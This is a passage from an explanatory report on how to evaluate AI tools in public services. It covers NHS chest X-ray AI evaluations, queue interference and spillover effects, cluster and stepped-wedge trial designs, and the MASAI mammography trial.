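### Evaluating the process

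A process evaluation examines what happens between the introduction of an intervention and its results. The MRC guidance *Process evaluation of complex interventions* (Moore, Audrey and colleagues, 2015) divides the subject into implementation, mechanisms and context.

For the X-ray software, implementation covers how many X-rays it read, which staff used it and what they changed to make it fit their work. Mechanisms are the ways people respond to it. If the hospital has told radiographers to form their own opinion before looking at the software's marks, an observer in the reading room can see whether they do. Context is whatever else affects the result, such as a flu season or a second scanner.

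A process evaluation can separate failures that look the same in the outcome figures. For example, waits for a CT scan might stay the same at two hospitals for different reasons. In one, the software's alerts go to a screen that nobody watches after five o'clock, so the hospital has failed to carry out the programme theory and could fix the problem by moving the alerts. In the other, radiographers follow the theory and report every marked X-ray within hours, but the scanner has no free appointments, so the theory was wrong about the scanner's capacity.

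The amount of use can be hard to define. Ventura and colleagues could not say what the best "dose" of their tool would be because patients used it in such different ways. Staff also use tools in different ways. One radiographer may check the software's marks on every X-ray and another only when unsure, so the average effect across both may not match the effect of either approach.

Stavropoulou and colleagues carried out this kind of research alongside LungIMPACT. Between September 2022 and January 2024, they visited sites, interviewed staff and the people developing the technology, and held workshops with patient groups. The trial collected X-rays until December 2024, so they finished their fieldwork before anybody knew the result. Moore and colleagues recommend analysing interviews before the result is known, because researchers who already know that a tool failed tend to notice remarks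 that explain the failure. However, the interviews could not cover the trial's last 11 months, when staff had more experience of the software.

### Complicated tools and complex services

Shiell, Hawe and Gold (2008), in *Complex interventions or complex systems?*, argue that health researchers use "complex" for two problems. The first is a complicated intervention, meaning one with many parts. Evaluating it takes more work, but an economist can list the parts, cost each one and measure the result with ordinary methods. The second is a complex system, such as a hospital or a school, which adapts to what people do to it, contains other systems that also adapt, and can respond out of proportion to the change.

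X-ray software with five functions that must exchange data with two hospital computer systems is complicated, but the service becomes complex when people adapt to the software. For example, GPs hear that reports are quicker and request more X-rays, while the department's manager sees shorter queues and cuts a reading shift. The effects of such changes can be out of proportion to their size. Because waits grow steeply near full capacity, a small rise in requests has little effect on waits in a department with spare capacity but can greatly lengthen them in one without it.

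This makes it risky to scale up the results of a small study. If one hospital saves 50 hours a month with the software, 60 hospitals might not save 3,000, because they could all compete for the same few radiographers. The software may also have effects that a count of individual patients misses, such as changes in how departments work together.

*Theorising interventions as events in systems* (Hawe, Shiell and Riley, 2009) treats an intervention as an event in the history of a place where people already have routines and relationships. Evaluators should therefore look at which activities the event displaces, which relationships it changes and where resources move. For example, a radiographer who used to ask a colleague about a doubtful X-ray might now ask the software. She gets an answer sooner, but the colleague loses conversations they may have been learning from. An evaluator could detect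 this by recording who asks whom for advice before the software arrives and again six months later.

Papoutsi and colleagues describe critics who think the MRC framework's version of complexity is too simple because it leaves the usual assumptions about evaluation in place. Papoutsi and colleagues also observed a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2017, where some of the 60 participants wanted to settle philosophical questions about causation before applying the concept, while others doubted that funders would be interested in them. The 2021 revision of the framework answers part of the criticism by including a systems perspective. It does not remove the suspicion, which Papoutsi and colleagues partly share, that researchers often call a topic complex to justify the method they already prefer.

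### Why services abandon technologies

Some tools have no lasting effect on a service because staff stop using them. *Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) sets out a framework for studying why, called NASSS, which stands for non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability. Staff may never adopt a technology, or may adopt it and then abandon it. It may work on one ward but not extend to the rest of the hospital, work in one hospital but not spread to others, or last only until the project funding ends.

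Researchers using NASSS examine seven domains:

- the condition or illness
- the technology, including the knowledge needed to use it and its supply
- the value proposition, meaning who benefits from it and how
- the adopters, who may be staff, patients or carers
- the organisation
- the wider system of policy, regulation and professional bodies
- how the technology and the service adapt to each other over time

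Evaluators rate each domain of the framework as simple, complicated or complex. Greenhalgh and colleagues found that programmes complex in several domains rarely, if ever, became part of routine care. Ventura and colleagues say researchers can use the framework to predict a programme's success as well as to evaluate it. Accuracy is only one feature of one domain, so a tool that reads X-rays accurately could still fall out of use in a hospital with nobody to maintain it.

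### The NHS chest diagnostics programme

The largest test of these ideas on AI in England was an evaluation of the AI Diagnostic Fund, the £21 million programme that NHS England announced in June 2023 to put AI for chest X-rays and CT scans into 66 trusts. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) commissioned the two-phase evaluation from its Rapid Service Evaluation Team, whose members work mainly at University College London, the Nuffield Trust and Cambridge.

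Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) report the first phase, which they designed around NASSS, in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*. They conducted 51 interviews with staff and suppliers, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. The material came from ten imaging networks (groups of trusts that cooperate on scanning) and six trusts within three of those networks.

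NHS England had expected the networks to sign contracts in November 2023 and the first hospitals to start using the tools in December. The three networks that the researchers studied closely signed in March, May and September 2024. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the tools, rising to 43 by June 2025, according to Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*.

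Much of the delay came from work that had little to do with the software's accuracy. Sixteen suppliers competed, and each network received between four and nine bids. Some members of the selection panels doubted they could tell the bids apart, and the paperwork was often too long or too technical to help them. The ten networks chose only two suppliers between them. All the networks then faced queries from losing bidders, including accusations of bias and legal challenges. After that, hospitals had to approve the software's safety and data protection, connect it to their imaging systems and train staff.

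Ramsay and colleagues also found that long waits and staff shortages gave NHS leaders a reason to buy AI quickly but left hospital staff with little time to install it, especially in winter. A dedicated project manager helped a good deal. In trusts without one, clinicians took on parts of the job on top of their own work and learned as they went.

The true picture may have been worse, because one of the two networks that declined to take part was having serious difficulties with the programme. (The researchers count 12 networks in this paper and 11 in the NIHR report.)

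The networks were also buying different interventions. Nine of the ten in Ramsay and colleagues' report chose software for X-rays and one chose software for CT scans. Eight wanted it to prioritise patients, five wanted it to spot misplaced feeding or breathing tubes, and three wanted it to find fractures in people with cancer. One network planned to let only radiologists use it, while another included nurse practitioners and all doctors. An average effect of AI across 66 trusts would mix these interventions, so a hospital deciding whether to prioritise X-rays from GPs could learn little from it.

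Deployment was so late that the first phase could not cover how staff used the tools with patients, but it did reveal a problem with measuring the tools' effects. NHS England required every trust to submit figures on its service before the software arrived, for comparison with figures from three, six and 12 months afterwards. Eight of the 11 networks had submitted theirs. Staff complained about the short deadlines, the amount of data and having to collect it from several computer systems.

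### What the second phase found

Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, in *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, set out a plan that other evaluators of a single AI tool could copy. The researchers planned to study three trusts closely and up to nine more in less detail. In the first three, they would interview up to 32 staff and 18 patients or carers and observe up to 30 meetings. The staff would include radiographers who read the images, GPs who request them and managers of the computer systems. The researchers also planned to analyse hospital records, build an economic model of the pathway, and look for unintended consequences and changes to the service over time. Hospital approvals took until September 2025, and the team had to report by the end of February 2026.

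Three of the evaluators gave the main findings in a Nuffield Trust interview, *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026). Where they could measure it, the software had prioritised about 90% of the images with a high suspicion of cancer, which is the first step in the programme theory above. Hospitals were also more likely to report these images within 24 hours than less urgent ones. This is weaker evidence for the second step than it may seem, because staff probably hurried some alarming referrals before they had any software.

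Results further along the pathway were inconsistent, with some trusts following up more people after the software arrived and others fewer. More follow-up might mean more cancers found or more false alarms, and less might mean fewer needless scans or more missed cancers. The evaluators did not know why the trusts differed, but suggested existing backlogs, steps hospitals took to reduce the risks of using AI, and differences in staffing as possible reasons.

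Outcomes were better in trusts that seemed to have no major shortage of CT capacity. This fits earlier evidence, since staff interviewed during LungIMPACT had also blamed full scanners. But the comparison covers only a small number of trusts, and they differ in other ways. One, for example, sent much of its image reading to an outside company. The evaluators added that a hospital whose reports are already quick may see little benefit. The software should therefore help most in hospitals with slow image reading and enough CT capacity.

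Care cost less after deployment than in the period just before it, and patients' health was slightly better. The gain in QALYs was negligible, however, so the case for the software depends almost entirely on costs. The cost records had notable gaps, and the evaluators had to ask hospitals to reconstruct what they had spent. Some hospitals had moved clinicians or IT staff into project roles, in some cases taking them off their normal duties entirely.

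A hypothetical example shows how much such a gap could matter. Suppose the software saves a trust £40,000 a year and adds 0.2 QALYs. At £25,000 per QALY, the net benefit is £5,000 + £40,000 = £45,000. If nobody recorded an IT specialist's secondment worth £50,000, the true figure for that year is −£5,000. The net benefit might well be positive again the following year because the trust pays for installation only once, so a longer evaluation would make the software look better in this respect.

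The comparison with the preceding period also has weaknesses. Hospitals under the greatest pressure had the strongest reason to seek help, and an unusually long queue tends to shorten even if nobody does anything. A trust that started in December would compare winter with autumn, when the number of people with chest infections is different. Preparation also took staff time, which could have made the months before deployment worse than normal. Trusts adopted the software over more than two years, so those still waiting could have shown how costs were changing without it.

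Angus Ramsay, one of the three evaluators, was most surprised by how much staff liked the tools, which they described as a reassuring second pair of eyes. This is useful evidence that staff won't abandon the tools, though they can value a tool that doesn't reduce waiting times. One trust had to give up its software anyway because the supplier went bankrupt.

His colleague Chris Sherlaw-Johnson was most surprised by how badly equipped many trusts were to monitor the effects of the software. NHS England did not seem to have considered this when it chose which sites to fund. Nuffield Trust's *Infographic* (2026) describes the technology as promising for wider use, but says that it needs better resourcing and that its effect on patients needs to be better understood.

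### The decision to extend the programme

In June 2026, three months after these findings appeared, ministers announced the £20 million rollout to every trust in England. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* calls the technology "proven". It cites "early data" in which radiologists took an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight days previously for the most complex cases, and states that more than four million patients have received a faster diagnosis or all-clear. The announcement does not mention the NIHR evaluation or LungIMPACT.

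The data are probably the same as those Rob Dale, NHS England's head of AI diagnostics, gave in *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article by the consultancy KPMG in Civil Service World. Reports on abnormal X-rays used to take about eight days and now take four, and the average for all X-rays fell from five days to four. By then the software had helped staff review 3.2 million X-rays, fewer than the government's figure of four million patients. Both figures appear to count everybody whose image went through the software, including people whose report came no sooner.

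The two averages also don't show whether people with normal X-rays now wait longer. If a quarter of all X-rays are abnormal, the figures imply that normal ones took four days before and still do. If 40% are abnormal, normal ones went from three days to four, so healthy people waited longer so that others could wait less. If 10% are abnormal, both groups wait less. This is only a rough check because the averages are rounded, but NHS England could answer the question by publishing the average for normal X-rays.

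Dale credits the programme's success partly to a decision to define the measures at the start and track them consistently across the country. That is hard to reconcile with what the evaluators found in the trusts, unless the claim applies mainly to reporting times. A radiology department's system holds the dates of an X-ray and its report, but following a patient to a diagnosis or treatment requires linking that system to other records, a step the first phase had identified as an obstacle.

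Faster reports are also the only benefit LungIMPACT had already confirmed; it did not find earlier scans or diagnoses. Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals using chest X-ray AI should not use it to prioritise the reading list in this context. Eight of the ten networks in the first phase had wanted the software for that purpose.

There is still a case for the government's decision. Ministers presented the software mainly as a second pair of eyes, and LungIMPACT did not test that use, because readers could see the software's marks on every day of the trial. If the marks help readers catch cancers they would have missed, patients could benefit even though the queue makes no difference. The evaluators describe the cost per trust as modest, and cancer charities support the rollout. But Michelle Mitchell, the chief executive of Cancer Research UK, said in the same announcement that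 AI can speed up diagnosis only with enough staff, capacity and well-designed pathways.

The standard of evidence matters beyond X-rays because the government is spending £8.1 million to test six other technologies and intends those that prove effective to follow "the same path".

### Do such studies explain much and predict little?

A manager in a trust still waiting for the software could fairly complain that this research explains what happened elsewhere but doesn't forecast what will happen in her hospital. In the second phase, the evaluators offered the same three reasons for a rise in follow-up as for a fall, so she can't use them to predict which to expect. NASSS has a similar weakness. Almost any hospital has difficulty in at least one of its domains, so a researcher who already knows that a project failed will find a cause. The first phase began in early 2024, after the programme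 had missed its original dates, so its researchers used the framework to explain a delay that had already happened.

Papoutsi and colleagues mention a journal special issue whose contributors wanted to move away from research designs that assume predictability. Some researchers would say that a manager should not ask for a precise forecast for her hospital, because one may be impossible if hospitals really are complex systems. That may be true, but it does not help her decide whether to sign a contract.

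These studies support conditional predictions. Ramsay and colleagues found that the factors behind the delays were similar to those in research on other health innovations. Somebody who knew that research in June 2023 could have warned that six months was too short for hospitals to choose, approve, connect and learn to use new software. The claim that fully booked scanners cancel out the gains from faster reading is also specific enough to test. The researchers can't estimate the size of the effect, which requires data such as the arrival rate of X-rays and the number of free appointments. Thompson and colleagues used such data to predict waiting times in Chicago fairly well.

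Evaluators can use the rollout to test their predictions. Civil Service World reported that 64 trusts were using the software by July 2026, which leaves about 60 of England's 124 acute trusts. Before each of these gets the software, evaluators could record how long patients wait for a report and for a CT scan, and write down how much sooner they expect patients to start treatment. A trust where reports take a week and the CT scanner has free appointments should gain the most. If it gains no more than a trust whose scanner is fully booked, the programme theory is wrong.

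## How can effects on people who never use the tool be measured?

When software brings forward a lung patient's CT scan in a hospital whose scanner is fully booked, another patient has to wait longer. That patient may be waiting for a kidney scan and may never have had a chest X-ray. An evaluator who follows only the patients whose X-rays went through the software will miss this delay, and it can even appear as a benefit in a randomised trial.

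### How a trial can mistake queue-jumping for improvement

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets a tool, and evaluators use the people who did not get it to estimate the counterfactual. This works only if one person's treatment does not change anybody else's outcome, which statisticians call the assumption of no interference. A trial of headache tablets meets this assumption because one patient's tablet does not affect another patient's headache. But patients of the same hospital share a queue, a budget and a workforce. If one patient gets Tuesday's appointment, another does not, and when a radiographer spends an hour on flagged images, the other patients lose that hour.

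Suppose 100 people are waiting for a clinic that sees ten a week. The first ten wait one week, the last ten wait ten weeks, and the average is 5.5 weeks. The clinic then buys a booking tool that puts the people it handles at the front of the queue and does nothing else. Evaluators choose at random which people the tool handles, then compare their average wait with everyone else's.

| Share handled by the tool | Wait with the tool | Wait without it | Difference | Wait for the whole queue |
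|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 5.5 weeks | – | 5.5 weeks |
| 25% | 1.8 weeks | 6.7 weeks | 4.9 weeks | 5.5 weeks |
| 50% | 3.0 weeks | 8.0 weeks | 5.0 weeks | 5.5 weeks |
| 75% | 4.3 weeks | 9.2 weeks | 4.9 weeks | 5.5 weeks |
| 100% | 5.5 weeks | – | – | 5.5 weeks |

Whatever share the evaluators choose, they estimate from their trial that the tool saves about five weeks. A manager who believed this and bought the tool for all 100 people would see no change in the average wait. A larger trial would only estimate the same misleading difference more precisely.

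Reordering a queue can still be worthwhile. If the tool had moved the sickest people forward, the clinic might have prevented some harm with the same ten appointments a week. To show that, evaluators would have to add up the health of everybody in the queue, including the people who moved back.

Interference can also hide a benefit. LungIMPACT randomised days to run with or without the software, but patients from all days joined the same queue for a scan. If the software had saved enough staff time for a hospital to open the scanner for longer, both groups of patients would have had their scans sooner, and comparing them would not have shown this benefit.

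### Direct, indirect, total and overall effects

Vaccine researchers have long dealt with interference, because vaccinating a child also protects her classmates. Two of them, Hudgens and Halloran, defined four effects that separate what happens to people who get a treatment from what happens to everyone else. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* (Jia, Boyer and colleagues, 2025) restates the definitions.

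In their notation, α is the share of a group that has the treatment. Ȳ(1; α) is the average outcome for people who have it, Ȳ(0; α) is the average for those who do not, and Ȳ(α) is the average for the whole group. The effects below describe a change from share α to share α′. For the booking tool, α is 0, α′ is 50% and the outcome is the wait in weeks, so a positive effect is an improvement.

| Effect | Formula | Booking tool |
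|---|---|---|
| Direct | Ȳ(0; α′) − Ȳ(1; α′) | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| Indirect | Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(0; α′) | 5.5 − 8 = −2.5 |
| Total | Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(1; α′) | 5.5 − 3 = 2.5 |
| Overall | Ȳ(α) − Ȳ(α′) | 5.5 − 5.5 = 0 |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. If nobody had the treatment before, the overall effect is a weighted average:

Overall effect = α′ × total effect + (1 − α′) × indirect effect = 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × (−2.5) = 0

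The indirect effect is a spillover. A trial within a single clinic estimates the direct effect, but a clinic deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know the overall effect. Jia and colleagues explain that to estimate the overall effect, researchers have to observe at least two groups that do not affect each other, with a different share treated in each. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls this assumption partial interference, meaning people can affect others in their own group but nobody outside it.

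To avoid this work, evaluators often multiply the direct effect by the number of people treated. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several research teams estimated the deaths prevented by vaccination this way, and described the result as a minimum because vaccines also protect the unvaccinated. Jia and colleagues tested that claim in an epidemic model. It held when the vaccine's effectiveness and the virus's transmissibility and deadliness all stayed constant. It could fail if the virus became more transmissible or more deadly, and for estimates of the deaths that further vaccination could have prevented, it could also fail if protection waned. Where people compete for places, there is even less reason to treat the figure as a minimum. For the booking tool, the calculation gives 50 people × 5 weeks = 250 weeks saved, but the true figure is zero.

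### Randomising whole sites

The simplest way to measure these effects is to randomise whole hospitals, schools or offices, so that people who share a queue are all in the same arm of the trial. Researchers call this a cluster randomised trial.

It needs a good number of sites, because patients at one site resemble each other. The intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) is the proportion of the variation in an outcome that comes from differences between sites. If a site contributes *m* patients, they provide as much information as this number of unrelated patients:

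m / [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

With 268 patients per site and an ICC of 0.05, each site provides about as much information as 19 independent patients. At that ICC, no site can provide more than 20 patients' worth, however large it is, so a trial that needs more information has to recruit more sites. According to *Randomised controlled trials of complex interventions and large-scale transformation of services* (2016), ICCs tend to be higher for process measures than for patients' outcomes. Waiting times are a process measure, so evaluators who rely on them may need more sites than they expect.

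A trial with very few sites can also mislead by chance. If two of four sites are chosen at random to use the tool, there are only six possible pairs, so a useless tool has a one in six chance of going to the two sites that would have done best anyway. If four of eight sites use it, the chance falls to one in 70.

*Telephone triage for management of same-day consultation requests in general practice* (Campbell, Fletcher and colleagues, 2014) reports the ESTEEM trial, which randomised 42 British GP practices between three ways of handling patients who rang for a same-day appointment. In some practices a GP phoned the patient back, in others a nurse did so with the help of decision software, and the rest carried on as usual. The clinician who phoned could give advice or book an appointment with a doctor or nurse.

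According to *Process evaluation for complex interventions in health services research*, the trial had no explicit programme theory but rested on the idea that assessing urgency by phone could reduce patients' contacts with primary care over the next 28 days. The number of contacts rose instead.

| Per patient over 28 days | GP phones back | Nurse phones back | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts with primary or emergency care | 2.65 | 2.81 | 1.91 |
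| Cost of the triage calls | £13.01 | £6.83 | £0 |
| Cost of other GP contacts | £51.66 | £57.25 | £66.39 |
| Total cost | £75.21 | £75.68 | £75.41 |

After adjusting for differences between practices and patients, Campbell and colleagues found 33% more contacts with GP triage and 48% more with nurse triage. These totals include the triage calls. Without them, patients had about 1.7 contacts after GP triage and 1.9 after nurse triage, so the GPs' calls replaced only a few appointments and the nurses' calls replaced almost none. Only 21% of patients who spoke to a GP, and 8% of those who spoke to a nurse, needed no further contact.

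The type of work changed more than the amount. With GP triage, face-to-face GP appointments fell by 39%, but phone consultations with GPs increased tenfold. With nurse triage, face-to-face GP appointments fell by 20% and nurses took on the calls. An evaluator who counted only face-to-face GP appointments would have called both systems a success. Campbell and colleagues conclude that a practice should consider the effects on its whole system before it introduces triage, and that nurse triage might suit a practice whose main aim is to reduce its GPs' workload.

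The researchers also checked for effects outside the practices. Emergency department visits were about the same in all three groups, so there was no sign that patients who disliked speaking to a nurse went to hospital instead. The trial was too small to rule out differences in rare harms.

However, ESTEEM followed only patients who asked for a same-day appointment, about 30% of a GP's workload. If triage made it harder for other patients to get a routine appointment, the trial would have missed it. Randomising sites avoids comparing people who compete for the same service, but evaluators still have to measure outcomes for people who never used the new system.

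The trial also shows how withdrawals can unbalance the groups in a cluster trial. Twelve practices withdrew after randomisation, ten of them from the nurse triage group. Campbell and colleagues suggest that many realised only then how much nursing time triage would take. The researchers replaced these practices with similar ones from a waiting list, but the practices that stayed may have been better staffed than average. If so, nurse triage would work less well in an ordinary practice than it did in the trial.

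### Induced demand

A service that becomes easier to use may attract more people. Induced demand is additional use that occurs because a service has become quicker, cheaper or easier to get, when people's needs have not changed. (Health economists also use a narrower term, supplier-induced demand, for care that a provider encourages and a well-informed patient would not have chosen.)

Suppose a benefits office receives 100 enquiries a day and spends ten minutes on each. An AI assistant cuts the time to eight minutes, which should free 200 minutes a day. If people hear that the office now answers quickly and send 125 enquiries, staff work the same 1,000 minutes as before, but an evaluator who timed a sample of enquiries would still report a 20% saving.

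*Evaluation of telephone first approach to demand management in English general practice* cites American research in which most telehealth phone consultations were new use rather than replacements for visits. The ESTEEM trial could not detect this kind of growth well because each practice recruited a set number of patients, so it measured how much care followed each request but not whether more people rang. Patients in the GP triage group did say it was easier to get through by phone.

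To measure induced demand, evaluators have to count requests from the whole population a service covers, such as everyone registered with a practice. They also have to find out who the new users are, because some of the extra enquiries may come from people who were entitled to a benefit but had given up trying to claim it. In that case, the growth is part of what the office wanted.

### Introducing a tool in random order

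Managers often refuse to leave half their sites without a tool they believe in. In a stepped-wedge trial, all sites start without the tool and eventually get it, in random order. Evaluators collect data throughout, so they can compare each site with the others and with itself before and after it gets the tool.

*Randomised controlled trials of complex interventions and large-scale transformation of services* compares an ordinary cluster trial with a stepped-wedge trial, using an imaginary weight-loss programme at eight clinics whose effect takes six months to appear. The ordinary trial would give a result after six months and expose four clinics to the programme. The stepped-wedge trial, adding one clinic a month, would take 14 months and might need 14 rounds of data collection. If the programme turned out to be useless, all eight clinics would by then have run it for at least six months.

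Another weakness of the design is that most of the data with the tool come from late in the trial, and most of the data without it come from early on. If the whole health service is improving, or a hard winter ends halfway through, the analyst has to separate that change from the tool's effect statistically. The design therefore suits a tool that managers will introduce everywhere anyway, especially if the evaluators also want to see how staff learn to use it.

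Changes to the tool make the problem worse. If the supplier updates the software in month five, the first clinics will have used the old version for several months, and the last clinics will never use it. An improvement after month five might come from the update, from growing experience or from something unrelated. Evaluators could ask the supplier to freeze the software during the trial, but a hospital is unlikely to want to postpone an update that fixes a dangerous fault. They could at least record which version each site uses each day and check whether the effect changes when the version changes.

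Sites that are still waiting can also stop being a fair comparison. Their staff may start using a similar product on their own, which researchers call contamination, and this makes the tool look less effective than it is. Managers may put off other improvements until the tool arrives, which makes it look more effective than it is.

### Randomising the share of people treated

None of these trials shows how the spillover changes as more people get the tool. A saturation design, which vaccine researchers call a two-stage randomised trial, can measure this. Researchers first randomly assign areas different shares of people who will get the tool, then randomly choose that share of individuals within each area.

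In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used this design to study a French programme in which private agencies gave unemployed young graduates intensive job-search counselling. Displacement occurs when one person gains at another's expense, for example when a counselled graduate gets a job ahead of an equally good candidate. The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into 47 sets of five similar areas. Within each set, they randomly assigned one area to each of five levels of counselling, offered to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers.

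Eight months later, the researchers looked at people who had been out of work at the start. Those offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people in the same areas who were not offered it. But the people not offered counselling in those areas were 2.1 points less likely to have a long-term job than similar people in areas with no programme. Adding the direct effect (2.5 points) and the indirect effect (−2.1 points) gives a total effect of 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

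Only about a third of those with an offer accepted it, and the rest faced the same extra competition as people without one. For every 1,000 people who took part, Crépon and colleagues estimate that 36 found long-term jobs because of the programme and 48 others in the same areas missed out on them. They warn against reading much into this net loss, because zero lies well within the margin of error. Had they compared people only within areas, they would have credited the programme with 57 jobs per 1,000 participants, or nearly ten for every €100,000 spent. By 12 months even the advantage over people in the same areas had gone.

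Displacement depended on how scarce jobs were. In areas with high unemployment during the 2008 recession, people without an offer were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job than people in areas with no programme, according to a summary by J-PAL, the researchers' own network. Elsewhere the effect was not significant. A tool that changes who gets the next free scan would be expected to show a similar pattern, since a place in the queue matters most when scanner time is scarce. This pattern also helps to explain why the earlier studies that Crépon and colleagues review disagree. An evaluation of a British programme for young unemployed people found no significant effect on others, while a Danish experiment found signs of a substantial one.

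The trial had several weaknesses that an evaluator of AI could meet too:

- It could not show that displacement grew with the share of people offered counselling. Eligible graduates were on average only 19% of the young people looking for similar jobs, so raising the share from 25% to 75% changed the proportion of the market with an offer by just 9.5 points.
- A rival scheme contaminated the comparison. In July 2008 the ministry launched a better-paid counselling contract, and the agencies began enrolling people from the control group. The researchers left the later entrants out of their analysis.
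- Displacement appeared among men and not among women, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain.
- They had no data on job seekers who were not eligible for the programme, so the true displacement may have been larger.

The design also depends on areas not affecting each other. Crépon and colleagues argue that French workers move little, since only 17% of eligible people who found a job had to move for it. Their results also held up when they excluded the region around Lille, where areas with and without the programme are next to each other.

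A ministry could use the same design for an AI tool that ranks benefit claims. It would randomly assign offices to have the tool rank none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of their claims, then compare how long unranked claims waited across offices. If those waits lengthened as the share rose, the tool would be shifting delay from some claimants to others. But two-stage trials like this are rare even in vaccine research, which Jia and colleagues attribute to their cost and the difficulty of justifying them.

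### When nobody will randomise

When a service has already bought the tool, or ministers have already chosen which sites go first, evaluators can use an interrupted time series. They measure an outcome many times before the tool arrives, project the trend forward and compare the projection with what happened. Suppose the average wait at a hospital is 12 weeks and has been falling by 0.2 weeks a month. Six months after the hospital introduces a tool, the wait is 10.2 weeks. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole 1.8-week fall to the tool, but on the earlier trend the wait would have fallen to 10.8 weeks, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 0.6 weeks.

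Because the figures cover everyone in the service, patients who lose a place in the queue count as much as those who gain one. The method needs a long run of consistent records and a clear starting date. It works poorly for a tool that staff adopt gradually, and each software update may cause another break in the series.

A before-and-after comparison also fails when something else changes at the same time, as often happens in public services. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how New Jersey replaced judges' discretion with an algorithmic risk assessment for people awaiting trial. The number of people in jail before trial has since fallen by 67%. But such tools often arrive together with wider criminal justice reforms, so the timing is weak evidence of how much of the fall the algorithm caused.

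The difference-in-differences method used in the study of stroke services compares changes at sites that have the tool with changes at sites still waiting for it, which removes trends that affect every site equally. It assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the tool, which is doubtful if the best-organised sites finished their preparations first. The comparison becomes impossible once every site has the tool.

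Interference between sites can also ruin the comparison. Suppose two neighbouring hospitals both have waits of 12 weeks. One buys a tool and hires two radiographers from the other to follow up its alerts. Its wait falls to 11 weeks and its neighbour's rises to 13. Comparing the two hospitals gives a saving of two weeks, although the average across both is still 12. Evaluators can look for this by adding a third hospital, too far away to lose staff or patients to the first, and checking whether the neighbour did worse than the distant one.

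### What AI trials have randomised

Some recent trials of AI have randomised groups. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) randomised courses rather than students, for ethical and instructional reasons. New courses joined in three terms, contributing 50 classes in all, and those that stayed for a second term had to switch between using the AI and not using it. This let the researchers account for changes from term to term, including students' growing use of AI on their own. Instructors also chose their measures of learning before they knew which group they would be in. However, switching risks contamination, because an instructor who has taught with a new AI tool may teach differently the following term without it.

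*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey, includes two cluster trials in mathematics, one with 839 Turkish high school students and one with 1,423 students. It covers only studies that tested what students could do without AI. The results therefore concern the students' own learning, and a school would need other evidence to know whether an AI tutor changed its teachers' workload or the attention other classes received.

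*Directional AI Advice* (2026) tested directly for spillovers in an experiment with a chatbot that patients could use to prepare for a visit to the doctor. The researchers took the doctors who had seen patients with access to the chatbot and checked whether their care for patients without access had changed. They found no spillover. They acknowledged that doctors may have talked to colleagues in the comparison group, which would have made a real effect look smaller, but judged this unlikely to change their conclusion. The test concerns doctors' habits, so it does not show what would happen to waiting times if every patient arrived with a list of questions from a chatbot.

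Randomising individuals is still informative if the evaluator knows what share of each person's colleagues had the tool. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a six-month experiment in which half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for emails, documents and meetings. Firms could buy only a small number of licences at the time, so the median worker had one close colleague with access, or about 12% of the team. The experiment therefore measured Copilot's effect on people whose colleagues mostly worked without it. A firm that buys it for everyone may get a different result, for example if people write longer documents that their colleagues have to read. With the same number of licences, firms could have given Copilot to every member of some randomly chosen teams and compared their work with that of teams that had none.

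## How are effects that appear late taken into account?

In the French trial of job counselling, the advantage seen at eight months had disappeared by 12. An evaluator of an AI tool can also stop too early, for three reasons. The outcome that matters, such as a death from cancer, may come years after the tool is used. Staff may work differently in their fifth year with the tool than in their first month. The supplier may replace the software before evaluators know what the old version did.

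### A breast screening trial

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared this with an arrangement in which software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. Researchers led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two arrangements between April 2021 and December 2022.

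Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the results available soon after screening. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, and false positives did not rise significantly. The researchers had to wait two years to count interval cancers, those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported that count almost five years after the first woman joined the trial.

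| Measure | When researchers can know it | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | During screening | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | After follow-up tests | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | After two years | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Advanced cancers at the next screening | After the next round | Unknown | Unknown |
| Deaths from breast cancer | After many years | Unknown | Unknown |

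MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new arrangement was not worse than the old one by more than a preset margin of 20%. Interval cancers were 0.88 times as common with AI as without it (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI arrangement passed. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that interval cancers became rarer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, 82 compared with 93. The count is correct, but chance could easily produce a difference of 11 (P = 0.41).

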